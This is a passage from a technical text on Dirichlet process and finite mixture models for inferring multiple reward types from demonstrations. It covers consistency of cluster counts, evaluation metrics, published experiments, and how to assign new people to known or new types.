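These results concern only the number of clusters, but in 2026 Ascolani also worked out their sizes. Suppose n observations come from a mixture with K components, and the analyst fits a Dirichlet process mixture with the right kind of component. For any fixed α, the posterior concentrates on mixtures in which the first K stick-breaking weights hold all but about n^(−1/2) of the total weight, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. For 10,000 observations, n^(−1/2) is 1%. Each true component matches exactly one of these K, and the errors in its position and weight shrink at about the same rate.

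This is surprising because several copies of a component could reproduce the data equally well. Ascolani explains it with the case K = 1. Using only the first component requires the first stick fraction to be near 1 and the first position to be near the truth. Using only the second requires the first fraction to be near 0, the second fraction to be near 1 and the second position to be near the truth. This extra condition gives the second arrangement less prior probability, so the first has higher posterior probability. Sharing the weight between two components also imposes extra conditions.

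The share of observations outside the first K components also goes to zero at a rate of about n^(−1/2). If α is large enough, the number of clusters stays between two multiples of α log n, as it does under the prior. The posterior therefore has K large clusters and a slowly growing number of tiny ones. Ascolani concludes that the clustering is much closer to the truth than one would expect from the number of clusters.

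The condition on α is demanding. The proofs use a lower bound on how well the model explains the data compared with the true mixture:

n^(−(DK + K − 1 + α)/2)

Here D is the dimension of the component parameters. If an event's prior probability shrinks faster than this, its posterior probability goes to zero. Ascolani bounds the prior probability of a count well below α log n by a multiple of n^(−3α/4), which shrinks fast enough only when α exceeds 2(DK + K − 1). For two components in two dimensions, this threshold is 10, and most analysts use much smaller values of α. It is unclear whether the growth result needs a large α. The result about shares holds for every α.

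Ascolani also settles how many components a truncated model needs, a question left open by Ishwaran and James's bounds on the distribution of the data. Any truncation with more components than the true mixture recovers the mixture at nearly the best possible rate, but reproducing the full posterior for the cluster labels requires a number of components proportional to log n. If the multiple is too small and α is large enough, the truncated and full posteriors for the labels become as different as two distributions can be. The theorem does not give the multiple, so an analyst can't use it to choose between 20 components and 50.

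All these results assume a fixed α and a correctly specified location family, in which the components have the same shape and differ only in position (for example, normal distributions with a known common covariance). The shared density must be smooth and positive everywhere, and the true positions must lie in a bounded region where G0 has positive density.

Trajectory likelihoods do not meet these assumptions. A record of route choices is discrete, and changing a driver's reward changes the shape of the distribution over records instead of just shifting it. Ascolani describes extending the proof to other kinds of component as a significant technical challenge, because a key inequality requires a location family. The calculation for drivers suggests a similar pattern of one large type and a few tiny ones, but nobody has proved it for reward mixtures.

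### Three ways to correct the count

A hyperprior on α restores consistency in some cases. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that with a hyperprior the posterior probability of the true number of clusters goes to 1 in settings where any fixed α fails. When few clusters appear, the posterior of α shifts towards zero, but slowly, because its mean shrinks like 1/log n. If all demonstrators belong to one type and α has a Gamma(1, 1) prior, the posterior mean of α is about 0.17 with 100 demonstrators, 0.10 with 10,000 and 0.07 with a million.

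The theorem covers location families whose density is positive on an interval and zero elsewhere, such as the uniform distribution. The true components must not overlap, and the hyperprior must have a sufficiently light tail. For one uniform component, the proof requires a gamma prior with a rate of at least 38. A Gamma(1, 38) prior has a mean of 0.03, compared with 1 for the popular Gamma(1, 1).

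This argument relies on the restriction to intervals, so it fails for reward types under the softmax rule. With uniform components, a randomly placed extra component would probably have produced some points outside the interval that contains the data. The average ratio, which was exactly 1 for drivers, is therefore below 1 and shrinks as the extra group gets larger, which limits the total odds of two clusters. Under the softmax rule, every reward can produce every record, so the average stays at 1 for groups of any size. Whether a hyperprior makes the number of reward types consistent is an open question.

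Another option is a mixture of finite mixtures, which puts a prior directly on K. Alamichel and colleagues credit Nobile with proving in 1994 that its posterior converges to the true number of components. If one and two components are equally probable beforehand and γ = 1, the total prior odds that some person has a separate type are about 2/n. These odds are 0.02 for 100 people and 0.0002 for 10,000, whereas in a Dirichlet process they stay near α.

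The proof requires that the data determine the mixture and that the components have exactly the right form. Short records may not determine the mixture, and Cai and colleagues showed that even a slight error in the components' form can make the estimated number of components grow without bound as data accumulate.

The analyst can also correct the mixture after fitting it. Guha and colleagues' merge–truncate–merge algorithm merges nearby components in each posterior draw and absorbs those with very small weights into their neighbours. The number of remaining components is a consistent estimate of the true number if the cut-offs for distance and weight shrink no faster than the posterior approaches the true mixture. Alamichel and colleagues extended this guarantee from Dirichlet process mixtures to Pitman–Yor mixtures and to finite mixtures with too many components.

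The cut-offs are hard to choose. For Pitman–Yor mixtures of one-dimensional normals with a known variance, Alamichel and colleagues' rate is 1/√(log n), which is 0.38 for 1,000 observations and still 0.27 for a million. Ascolani's result for the Dirichlet process would allow cut-offs that shrink at nearly 1/√n. No comparable rate seems to exist for reward functions. Miller and Harrison add that an analyst who ignores tiny clusters is no longer using the Dirichlet process mixture, and that it is unclear which model, if any, would justify the procedure.

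### How much the problem matters in practice

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, asked how worried analysts should be about this inconsistency. They simulated two-dimensional data from four normal distributions, one of which supplied only 1% of the points. They fitted both mixtures of finite mixtures and Dirichlet process mixtures, the latter with an Exponential(1) prior on α (the same as Gamma(1, 1)).

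With 500 points, both models usually favoured four clusters. With 10,000, the Dirichlet process tended to add small extra clusters, and in some data sets its most probable number of clusters was above four. When the researchers used the variation of information to choose a single partition, it had four clusters in all 50 data sets, even where four had a low posterior probability. Other summaries made the overcounting much worse, and one that maximised an approximate expected adjusted Rand index produced 161 clusters for one data set.

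Using the wrong component shape distorted the estimated number of clusters more than using a Dirichlet process prior did. Chaumeny and colleagues refitted the 10,000 points with components that could not represent correlation between the two dimensions, although one of the true clusters was correlated. The clustering estimate based on the variation of information then had seven clusters in most data sets under both priors. In the example they examined, four components together covered the correlated cluster.

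They also analysed gene activity in 3,005 mouse brain cells of seven known types. When the components allowed correlations, both models favoured eight clusters. When they did not, the mixture of finite mixtures favoured 16 and the Dirichlet process 18. Even the eight clusters matched the known types poorly, as the chosen partitions had an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.38. An estimate close to the true number of types is therefore poor evidence that the clusters match those types.

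Chaumeny and colleagues recommend mixtures of finite mixtures because they have better theoretical properties, but found that they often give similar results to Dirichlet process mixtures. For reward types, this suggests checking the choice model before the prior.

### Longer records from the same people

Suppose the same 100 drivers keep driving. The prior on their groupings does not change, while the evidence grows with every trip. After 50 trips, a coast lover's record favours the coast type over the motorway type by 68 nats on average. If the town's types are well separated, the labels soon become almost certain. α also matters less, because the effect of changing it does not grow with the records. If the analyst adds drivers instead, α continues to affect the number of small types.

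Longer records also remove spurious divisions between people with exactly the same reward. Suppose two drivers both have the reward (2, 0, 0), α = 1, and G0 is standard normal. Before any trips, the drivers are equally likely to share a type or to have different ones. The odds that their types differ are typically about 0.06 after 100 trips each and about 0.006 after 1,000. Separate types require two draws from G0 that both fit closely, and such draws become rarer as longer records narrow the range of rewards that fit.

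With enough data, the mixture assigns people to different types even if their rewards differ only slightly. If one driver has the reward (2, 0, 0) and another has (1.9, 0, 0), the evidence at first favours a shared type, by about 130 to 1 after 2,300 trips each. It then shifts, and favours separate types after nearly 20,000 trips. The inferred number of types can therefore change even after years of stability.

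As data accumulate on a fixed group of people, K_n approaches the number of distinct rewards among them, provided that the choice model is right and the situations they face reveal the differences. If all 100 drivers have slightly different rewards, K_n approaches 100, which is correct but does not help someone who wants to know how many broad kinds of driver the town has.

An analyst who suspects a few sharply distinct types should generally prefer longer records from each person to records from more people. Once records are long, doubling their length roughly halves the odds of a spurious one-person type. If preferences vary continuously, a model that allows variation within types is a better choice.

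### Reporting a count that does not depend on sample size

A report should give K_n and also the number of types above a stated size, with its posterior probabilities. The threshold should be a share of the demonstrators, such as 5%, rather than a fixed number of people, because the number of types with at least five members still grows with log n under a Dirichlet process prior. In a large population, the expected number of types that hold at least 5% of demonstrators does not depend on n. Under the same prior, it is 2.2 at α = 0.5, 3.0 at α = 1 and 5.5 at α = 5. Comparing the posterior with these figures shows how much the data contributed.

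The analyst should choose the threshold on practical grounds before seeing the results, and repeat the analysis with several values of α or several hyperpriors. In the Irish degree applications, two analyses with very different values of α gave the same number of large types but different total numbers of types.

A threshold can also hide a real minority. A 5% threshold would remove a group of 20 coast lovers among 1,000 drivers, however clear their preference was. The report should list smaller types separately and give the share of posterior draws in which their members stay together. Chaumeny and colleagues believe that the Dirichlet process's spurious clusters are spread across the draws, with no fixed membership. If a small type has the same members in nearly every draw, under several values of α, those people's records deserve a closer look.

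## Testing whether known types are recovered

Before relying on a mixture model's types, an analyst can test it on simulated demonstrators whose types are known. The simulation should resemble the real study:

1. Keep the real environment and reward features, the real number of demonstrators and the real record lengths.
2. Choose the true reward functions, including some that lead to similar behaviour.
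3. Give each demonstrator a type and a β, and simulate their choices.
4. Fit the model with the same prior, sampler, run length and method of choosing a partition as in the real analysis.
5. Compare the fitted types with the true ones, and repeat the test on many simulated data sets.
6. Vary the number of types, their sizes, the record length and β, one at a time.

One setting should have a single type, to measure how often the model infers extra types. Another should violate the model's assumptions, for instance by including drivers who repeat the previous day's route out of habit.

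Small types need a separate test. Zhu and colleagues gave one combination of reward and temperature a weight of 2%, or about six of 300 trajectories. Their estimates of this weight averaged 1.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.43 percentage points. But they fixed the numbers of rewards and temperatures in advance, so the test does not show whether a model that infers these numbers would find such a small group.

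A bad result can come from the search instead of the model. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with three rewards, two temperatures and 300 trajectories, the average reward error rose from 0.07 to 0.18 when trajectories grew from 100 actions to 2,000, although more data should help. The standard deviation across simulations rose from 0.03 to 0.24, which suggests that some fits got stuck at poor local optima. Starting the fits at the true types would help show whether this was the cause.

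### What each measure can miss

For a true reward r and a learned reward r̂, the expected value difference (EVD), or value lost, is

EVD = V(optimal policy for r; r) − V(optimal policy for r̂; r)

Here V(policy; r) is the expected discounted total of r under that policy. Analysts usually average the EVD over trajectories or demonstrators.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares partitions by counting pairs of people:

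ARI = (S − E)/(M − E)

S is the number of pairs of people who share a type in both partitions. E is the average of S when we shuffle people at random but keep the type sizes fixed. For M, we count the pairs that share a type in each partition and average the two counts.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one partition tells us about the other. A common version is

NMI = 2I/(H_1 + H_2)

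where H_1 and H_2 are the entropies of the two partitions and I is their mutual information. This equals 1 − VI/(H_1 + H_2), where VI is the variation of information.

Suppose that 50 drivers love the motorway, 45 the main road and 5 the coast road, with a reward of 2 for the favourite and 0 for the others. The table scores five wrong groupings, assuming that each fitted type learns its majority's favourite road:

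| Fitted grouping | Types | Average EVD | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast lovers join the motorway type | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Motorway lovers split into two equal types | 4 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Ten motorway lovers and ten main-road lovers swap types | 3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Everyone has a separate type | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Everyone shares one type | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores look good in the first row, although the model has lost a whole type, so an analyst who cares about minorities should check each true type separately. In the third row, the number of types is correct, but a fifth of the drivers are assigned to the wrong type. Katupilla and Lakshminath's three-type test is a published example of this problem, since it reportedly found the correct number of types but had an ARI of only 0.48 to 0.58. NMI is also above zero when everyone is put in a separate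 type, while ARI is zero.

EVD can be zero for a wrong partition when types behave alike. If half the drivers have rewards (2, 1, 0) and half have (2, 0, 1), merging them leaves EVD at zero because the motorway is everyone's best road. If the motorway closes, half of them will be assigned the wrong road under the merged type and lose 1 each. Computing EVD in both the original environment and a changed one would reveal the error.

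A model can also match the population's overall behaviour without recovering the types. Zhu and colleagues measured how far each model's expected frequencies of states and actions were from the true ones. With three rewards and two temperatures, the average error was 0.076 for their model and 0.075 for a model with six rewards and a shared temperature. But their ARIs, which compared combinations of reward and temperature, were 0.92 and 0.57 respectively.

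Held-out likelihood is the probability that the fitted model gives to records left out of the fitting. Unlike EVD, it depends on how well the model describes people's errors. Leaving out some of each person's trips tests the assignment of people to types, while leaving out whole people tests the estimated rewards and type shares. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with two rewards and two temperatures, using a shared temperature lowered the held-out log-likelihood by about 0.002 nats per action, which adds up to 2.2 nats for a trajectory of 1,000 actions and about 650 nats for the 300 held-out trajectories. Held-out likelihood cannot detect duplicate types, because splitting a type into two identical copies leaves every prediction unchanged.

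Sometimes the supposedly true types are too coarse. Mone and colleagues recorded six policies of a simulated robot arm. Their method, which clusters trajectories by behaviour before learning rewards, found twelve groups. The ARI was 0.63 and the NMI 0.84, close to the scores for splitting each of six equal types in half. Each policy reached its goal in two ways, with the elbow bent in one direction or the other, so the method had found a real difference in behaviour but not in goals.

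### Tests on a grid and a simulated highway

Choi and Kim tested their Dirichlet process mixture on an 8 × 8 grid, divided into 16 regions of four cells. The agent could move in four directions, but with probability 0.2 it moved at random. Each test had three reward functions, in which each region had a 0.2 probability of having a nonzero reward, and these rewards were drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Choi and Kim generated between 2 and 12 trajectories of 40 steps for each reward function and averaged their results over ten random problems.

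With few trajectories, neither the Dirichlet process mixture nor expectation-maximisation (EM) had a clear advantage in EVD over fitting each trajectory separately. With more trajectories, both did better than separate fits, and the Dirichlet process mixture beat EM whether EM was allowed three, six or nine types.

Each randomly generated reward function has a 2.8% chance of being zero everywhere, so about 8% of these problems would include at least one such function unless Choi and Kim discarded them. For an agent with no rewards, every policy is equally good, so its EVD is zero whatever the model learns.

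The highway test had three lanes and slower traffic to overtake. One simulated driver preferred the left lane at high speed, another the right lane at high speed, and both avoided collisions. The third preferred to drive slowly and hit other cars. The reward used six yes-or-no features: one for collisions, three for the lanes and two for the speeds. Choi and Kim generated three 40-step trajectories per driver and repeated the test on ten data sets. The table gives averages with standard errors:

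| Method | Types found | NMI | EVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trajectory | – | – | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| EM, up to three types | 2.20 ± 0.20 | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 4.53 ± 0.96 |
| EM, up to six types | 3.10 ± 0.18 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.57 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform G0 | 3.30 ± 0.15 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Dirichlet process, normal G0 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |

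The improvement over separate fits is more than two standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The comparison with EM is much less convincing. EM did far worse when allowed exactly the right number of types than when allowed six, which suggests that it often started from poor initial values and merged two drivers into one type. Choi and Kim attribute EM's results to local optima, but they mention restarting it only in their Mario experiment.

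A single bad run could explain the whole gap between six-type EM and the Dirichlet process. If nine data sets had an EVD of 0.32 and one had an EVD of 6.0, the average and standard error would be 0.89 and 0.57. EM would then have done as well as the Dirichlet process on the other nine, and more restarts might have fixed the tenth.

The test was also small and easy, with only nine trajectories, equal numbers from each driver, and preferences that the features described directly. Choi and Kim do not state α, but at α = 1 the expected number of types among nine trajectories is 2.8 under the prior. Finding about three is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the high NMI is more informative. They tried two choices of G0 but did not vary the noise or the relative sizes of the types.

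### Two ways of sorting onions

Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, object to likelihoods that multiply action probabilities, as Choi and Kim's does. Suppose one road out of town leads straight to work, another forks into two roads that also lead there, and all three routes have the same total reward. In Choi and Kim's model, drivers take each road out of town half the time, so the three routes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The maximum-entropy rule that Arora and colleagues prefer gives each route probability 1/3, because a route's probability depends only on its total reward. If drivers really use the routes equally, Choi and Kim's model would wrongly infer that they prefer the road with the fork.

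This problem, called label bias, comes from planning with a maximum. Zhu and colleagues also multiply action probabilities, but their version of the Bellman equation gives extra value to a road that leaves more good options open. Without discounting, each route in this example then has a probability of 1/3.

Arora and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that removed blemished onions from a conveyor belt. The demonstrator used two techniques the researchers had seen workers use on a real processing line. It either picked up and inspected each onion, or rolled its gripper over the onions to check many at once. The average value lost, a measure much like EVD, fell as demonstrations accumulated and was very low with 64 trajectories. It was consistently lower than with Choi and Kim's method, and highest with EM. Most runs found two types, but a few found only one.

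They also had the robot sort 12 blemished and 12 good onions using the rewards learned by each method, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Inspecting: blemished removed | Inspecting: good removed | Rolling: blemished removed | Rolling: good removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's own | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Maximum entropy | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| EM | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

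The new method came closest to the demonstrator, but it removed only one more blemished onion than Choi and Kim's method with each technique. That difference is too small to show which likelihood is better. One badly estimated weight also sometimes made the robot pick up and put down the same onion repeatedly.

### Comparison with a chosen fixed number

A fair test should include finite mixtures in which the analyst chooses the number of types, K, with an information criterion such as BIC. For the five coast lovers among 100 drivers, adding a type would add two reward differences and one weight to the model, for a BIC penalty of 1.5 × log 100, or 6.9 nats. The type shares would add another 19.9 nats to overcome, because coast lovers would have a weight of only 5%. Overcoming the total of about 27 nats would take four trips from each coast lover, compared with 21 nats and three trips in the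 earlier Dirichlet process calculation.

With 16 reward weights, the BIC penalty would rise to 39 nats. The corresponding penalty in a Dirichlet process mixture depends on the width of G0, so either method could find more types than the other.

Published tests of reward mixtures mostly compare against values of K set in advance. Choi and Kim used three, six and nine in their grid test, and Bighashdel and colleagues used two and five. Mone and colleagues showed how much a wrong K can lower the ARI. On a simulated one-legged robot with three kinds of behaviour, a fixed-K method scored 1.00 with K = 3, 0.36 with K = 6 and 0.13 with K = 12. An analyst who chose K using BIC might have avoided the wrong values.

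Zhu and colleagues used BIC but compared only finite mixtures. Zuccato and colleagues' test on pairwise comparisons is closer to what is needed because it compared a Dirichlet process mixture with finite mixtures chosen by an elbow plot. A direct test for reward functions would fit both kinds of model to the same simulated data, with many restarts for each value of K.

### Checks when the true types are unknown

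With real data, an analyst can use a posterior predictive check to test whether the model produces records like the observed ones. For each of many posterior draws, the analyst simulates a new data set with the same people and situations, then compares some feature of it with the same feature of the real data.

The feature should be one the model could get wrong. Suppose a driver takes the motorway five mornings in a row, then the coast road for the next five. The softmax model treats the order of trips as random, so given five trips by each road, the expected number of route changes is five. The chance of only one change is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. If many drivers have records like this, the model is missing habits, roadworks or changes of goal.

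Differences within a type are also useful. In the earlier example of drivers who love the motorway by varying amounts, the model puts the less keen half in a type that takes it on 69% of trips. With 100 trips each, chance alone would give the drivers' individual shares a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, but the actual figure would be about 7.6 because their preferences differ. The extra variation would suggest a continuous range of preferences instead of two types.

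We can check a modest change in α without a new run by reweighting the existing posterior draws. The prior probability of a partition with t types depends on α only through α^t and a factor that is the same for all partitions, so we multiply each draw's weight by (new α/old α)^t. If three types have posterior probability 60% and four have 40% at α = 1, these become 23% and 77% at α = 5. A similar correction works for G0, using the ratio of the new and old prior densities for each type's reward. Neither correction can recover groupings that the chain never visited, so larger changes need a new run.

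Finally, the analyst can leave out a random tenth of the people, refit the model, and check whether those who remain stay in the same groups. The Dirichlet process suits this check because removing people does not change the prior for the rest, so any change in their grouping, beyond sampling error, comes from losing the removed people's data. Small types are easily disrupted, since if ten of 100 drivers are left out, a type of five keeps all its members only 58% of the time. The analyst should therefore repeat the check many times and record how often the remaining members stay together.

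Stable types can still be wrong. If a model with a fixed β splits people who all prefer motorways into two types according to how consistently they choose them, it will probably make the same split whichever people the analyst leaves out.

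## Assigning a new person to a known or a new type

After fitting a mixture, an analyst may need to assign people who were not in the original data. Rerunning the sampler with each new person included would give the best answer, but this is slow because it requires repeated planning. It is much quicker to keep the fitted types and check which one, if any, suits the new person.

### The predictive rule

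The rule is the one that Gibbs sampling uses to update a label, with the newcomer as the last person to arrive in the Chinese restaurant process. If D is the newcomer's record and n_k is the number of people in type k, then

P(type k | D) ∝ n_k × P(D | r_k)

P(new type | D) ∝ α × ∫ P(D | r) dG0(r)

These weights depend on the current types, so the analyst should add them up over many posterior draws before rescaling them to sum to one.

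Suppose a town has eight motorway lovers with reward (2, 0, 0) and three coast lovers with reward (0, 0, 2), with α = β = 1. G0 gives each road an independent standard normal reward. A newcomer takes the coast road once. The weights are 8 × 0.107 = 0.85 for the motorway type, 3 × 0.787 = 2.36 for the coast type and 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 for a new type, because G0 treats the three roads alike. The table gives the resulting probabilities, and shows what happens if the newcomer keeps making the same choice or takes the main road instead:

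| Newcomer's record | Motorway type | Coast type | New type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast once | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Coast twice | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| Coast three times | 1% | 93% | 6% |
| Main road once | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Main road twice | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| Main road three times | 9% | 3% | 88% |

A single trip by the main road looks like a motorway lover's occasional deviation. A second makes a new type the most probable explanation.

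Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to assign a new trajectory to a type, but they assume it comes from one of the known types. The two types in this town take the main road equally rarely, so the rule would give the main-road driver a 73% chance of being a motorway lover, whether after one trip or a hundred.

A person can also look like a new type because they are unusually consistent. A coast lover with β = 1 would rarely take the coast road 20 times in a row, so if the newcomer does, the probability of a new type rises back to about 10%, even though the newcomer and the coast type prefer the same road. Giving each person a separate β would prevent this.

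### Choi and Kim's shortcut

Choi and Kim avoid the integral over G0 by replacing the whole distribution with a single reward r̂, the one that maximises the prior density times the likelihood of the newcomer's record alone. This gives a simple formula for the newcomer's expected reward:

E[r | D] ≈ (1/Z) × [α P(D | r̂) r̂ + (1/N) Σ Σ n_k P(D | r_k) r_k]

The sums run over N posterior draws and the types in each draw, and Z is the total of the weights. After one coast trip, r̂ is (−0.24, −0.24, 0.49), and the formula gives an expected reward of about (0.42, −0.03, 1.34).

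The shortcut makes a new type look too probable because it chooses r̂ after seeing the record. The reward r̂ gives one coast trip a probability of 0.51, while the average over G0 is 0.33. The next table compares the probability of a new type under the two calculations:

| Newcomer's record | Average over G0 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coast once | 9% | 14% |
| Coast three times | 6% | 18% |
| Main road twice | 56% | 75% |
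| 10 trips: 8 coast, 1 by each other road | 4% | 20% |
| 100 trips in the same proportions | 0.5% | 25% |

If the newcomer's type is new, the two calculations soon agree. For a typical coast lover, more data do not remove the error, because with a long record r̂ fits about as well as the coast type's own reward. The shortcut's probability of a new type then settles near α/(n_k + α), or 1 in 4. The error barely changes the expected reward, since r̂ is by then almost the same as the coast reward, but it matters if someone reads the shortcut's figure as the probability that the newcomer's type is new. Choi and Kim's demonstration program displayed the probability of a Mario player belonging to each type or to a new one, and a display like that should use the average over G0.

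Monte Carlo averaging corrects the error. The analyst draws many rewards from G0, computes the probability of the record under each, and takes the mean. For one coast trip, 1,000 draws give 0.33 with a standard error of 0.007. The analyst can reuse the same draws for every newcomer, and so has to plan for each drawn reward only once.

Neal's warning about using only a few draws also applies here when there are many reward weights, because a few draws can make a new type look much too improbable. The analyst can then draw rewards from a distribution q centred on r̂ and multiply each likelihood by G0(r)/q(r). This keeps the average correct and concentrates the draws on the rewards that contribute most to it.

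### Results for new trajectories

Choi and Kim tested their transfer rule on the simulated highway described earlier. For each of ten data sets, they picked one of the three drivers at random, generated 20 new trajectories, and measured the expected value difference (EVD):

| Method | EVD on new trajectories |
|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trajectory | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM, up to three types | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
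| EM, up to six types | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform G0 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| Dirichlet process, normal G0 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

Using the earlier drivers' data reduced the loss by about a quarter compared with fitting each new trajectory alone. The advantage over six-type EM was only about one standard error. The Dirichlet process also did better than EM on new trajectories in the grid problem. Every new driver on the highway belonged to a type already in the data, so that test does not show whether the method recognises a driver of a new type.

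### Choosing what to do for the newcomer

A robot or a route planner has to act before the newcomer's type is certain. It can average the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the smallest expected loss. This holds because a fixed policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards at each state, so averaging it over the possible reward functions gives the policy's value under the average reward function.

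Averaging rewards over types can produce a policy that neither type would choose. Suppose the rewards for the motorway, main road and coast road are (2, 1.2, 0) for motorway lovers and (0, 1.2, 2) for coast lovers, and the newcomer is equally likely to be either type. The average is (1, 1.2, 1), so the planner recommends the main road. This is sensible for a single trip, since the main road is worth 1.2 to either type, while guessing the newcomer's favourite road is worth 1 on average. It would be a poor permanent policy, because a few observations would show which road the newcomer prefers. Once either type's probability passes 60%, that type's favourite road has the highest average reward.

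The average also depends on the scale of the rewards, which choices alone do not determine. If a new person has a 70% probability of being the motorway type, with rewards (2, 0, 0), and a 30% probability of being a very consistent coast type, with rewards (0, 0, 6), the average is (1.4, 0, 1.8). The planner would then recommend the coast road, even though the person probably prefers the motorway. Normalising the rewards first would reverse the recommendation, so the analyst needs to decide whether consistency should count as a stronger preference.

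Acting on the most likely type avoids compromises between types and problems with differing reward scales, but it ignores how bad a mistake would be. It suits cases where the system must commit to one recognisable style.

Averaging actions is riskier than averaging rewards. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average steering angle leads into it. Blended actions can still work when the styles are compatible. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, first try to imitate each newcomer with a weighted average of known strategies' actions. If the imitation misses a set threshold, they train a new strategy and keep it only if it fits better. They tested this with 28 people who showed a robot arm their preferred table-tennis stroke. Participants rated the blends at 66.9 for performing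 the task and 96.6 for matching their style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for policies learned from scratch.

This approach can explain someone who falls between two types without adding a third, which a Dirichlet process mixture of fixed rewards cannot do. But its number of strategies is no more reliable as a count of types. In simulations with 100 demonstrations built from five basic policies, Chen and colleagues found 17, 10 and 6 strategies in three tasks.

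### Asking for another demonstration

The system can also wait for more evidence. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have a robot request demonstrations until it is confident that its policy is good enough. They measure the loss relative to acting at random:

normalised loss = [V(best policy) − V(robot's policy)] / [V(best policy) − V(random policy)]

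The robot computes this loss for many rewards drawn from the posterior. It stops asking for demonstrations when a high percentile of the losses, such as the 90th or 95th, falls below a chosen threshold. In a 5 × 5 grid with one demonstrator, the estimated upper bound on the loss came close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

The same rule works with types. After the newcomer's first coast trip, the planner would recommend the coast road. There is a 24% chance that the newcomer is a motorway lover, for whom the normalised loss would be 1.5, worse than a random choice. A planner that must be 90% confident of a small loss should therefore request another trip. After a second coast trip, that chance falls to 4%, and most new types that fit two coast trips also favour the coast, so the planner can stop requesting trips.

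*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model that keeps a probability for each user type and averages over types to predict the answer to each unasked question. These predictions let it estimate how much each answer would reveal. For our newcomer, a choice between the motorway and the coast would separate the known types quickly, but only a choice that includes the main road could reveal someone who prefers it.

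*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) treats a human collaborator's type as a hidden variable in the robot's planning problem. The robot updates its belief about the type as the person acts, and it accounts for its uncertainty when choosing its own actions. In tests on data from human subjects, the learned policies performed about as well as policies from a model that an expert wrote by hand. The set of types was fixed, so a person with a new preference would still have been matched to an existing type.

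### Rare preferences take longer to recognise

The weight n_k makes a newcomer with a rare preference look like a member of a common type at first. If the town has 95 motorway lovers and five coast lovers, a newcomer who takes one coast trip has a 70% chance of being a motorway lover and a 27% chance of being a coast lover. A second coast trip raises the chance of being a coast lover to 71%.

When there are more existing drivers, it takes more trips to assign a driver with a preference nobody has shown before to a new type. With 11 existing drivers, two trips by the main road were enough to make a new type the most probable. With 100 drivers, the probability of a new type is 12% after two such trips, 44% after three and 83% after four. With 1,000 drivers, it takes five trips for a new type to become the most probable.

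This caution is right on average if newcomers resemble the original population. In the town of 100, motorway lovers make more coast trips in total than the few coast lovers. But the people with rare preferences bear most of the mistakes. An analyst who considers those mistakes especially serious should keep the probabilities as they are and ask for more evidence before acting. If the newcomers come from another town, the type sizes may be wrong, and a hierarchical model would be more suitable.

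### When to refit the model

The predictive rule keeps the old types fixed. This is a good approximation for one newcomer who fits an established type, but it can miss a preference that several newcomers share if none of them reveals it clearly alone. It also doesn't reassign people from the original fit who may belong to a new type.

The analyst can check how much a newcomer changes the posterior without planning again for the old types. Each stored draw receives a weight equal to the probability that it gave to the newcomer's record:

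[Σ n_k P(D | r_k) + α ∫ P(D | r) dG0(r)] / (n + α)

If the weights are similar across draws, the old posterior is still adequate. If a few draws hold most of the weight, the analyst should rerun the sampler, starting from the old types plus a new one for each person who probably needs it.

Another reason to refit the model is that more newcomers than expected seem to belong to new types. With α = 1 and 100 people already in the data, the expected number of new types among the next 100 people is about 0.7 under the prior. Five new types would be very surprising and would suggest that the population has changed, that α is too low, or that the choice model does not fit the newcomers.

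### Adapting without discrete types

A system can adapt to a newcomer without assigning a type. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (May 2026), Sun, Xu and Wei train a transformer on comparisons from many people whose reward weights may vary continuously. The transformer predicts a newcomer's next choice from a few of that person's earlier comparisons, without refitting its parameters.

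Sun and colleagues mathematically analyse a version of the model with one simplified layer. Let φ be the difference in features between two responses, and let z be 1 if the person prefers the second response and −1 otherwise. The model averages zφ over the person's earlier comparisons and applies a fixed linear transformation to estimate the reward weights. They prove that this can give wrong probabilities for some people even with unlimited comparisons.

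An example with one feature shows why. If φ is always 1 or −1 and the person's weight is θ, the average of zφ tends to tanh(θ/2), which flattens out as θ grows. A linear rule that is correct at θ = 1 estimates θ = 4 as about 2.1. It then predicts that the person will choose the better response 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

Sun and colleagues' theorem proves a limit on this simplified transformer. It does not establish their broader conclusion that binary comparisons alone are not enough to adapt to unseen people, since ordinary maximum likelihood can recover θ from enough varied comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry model.

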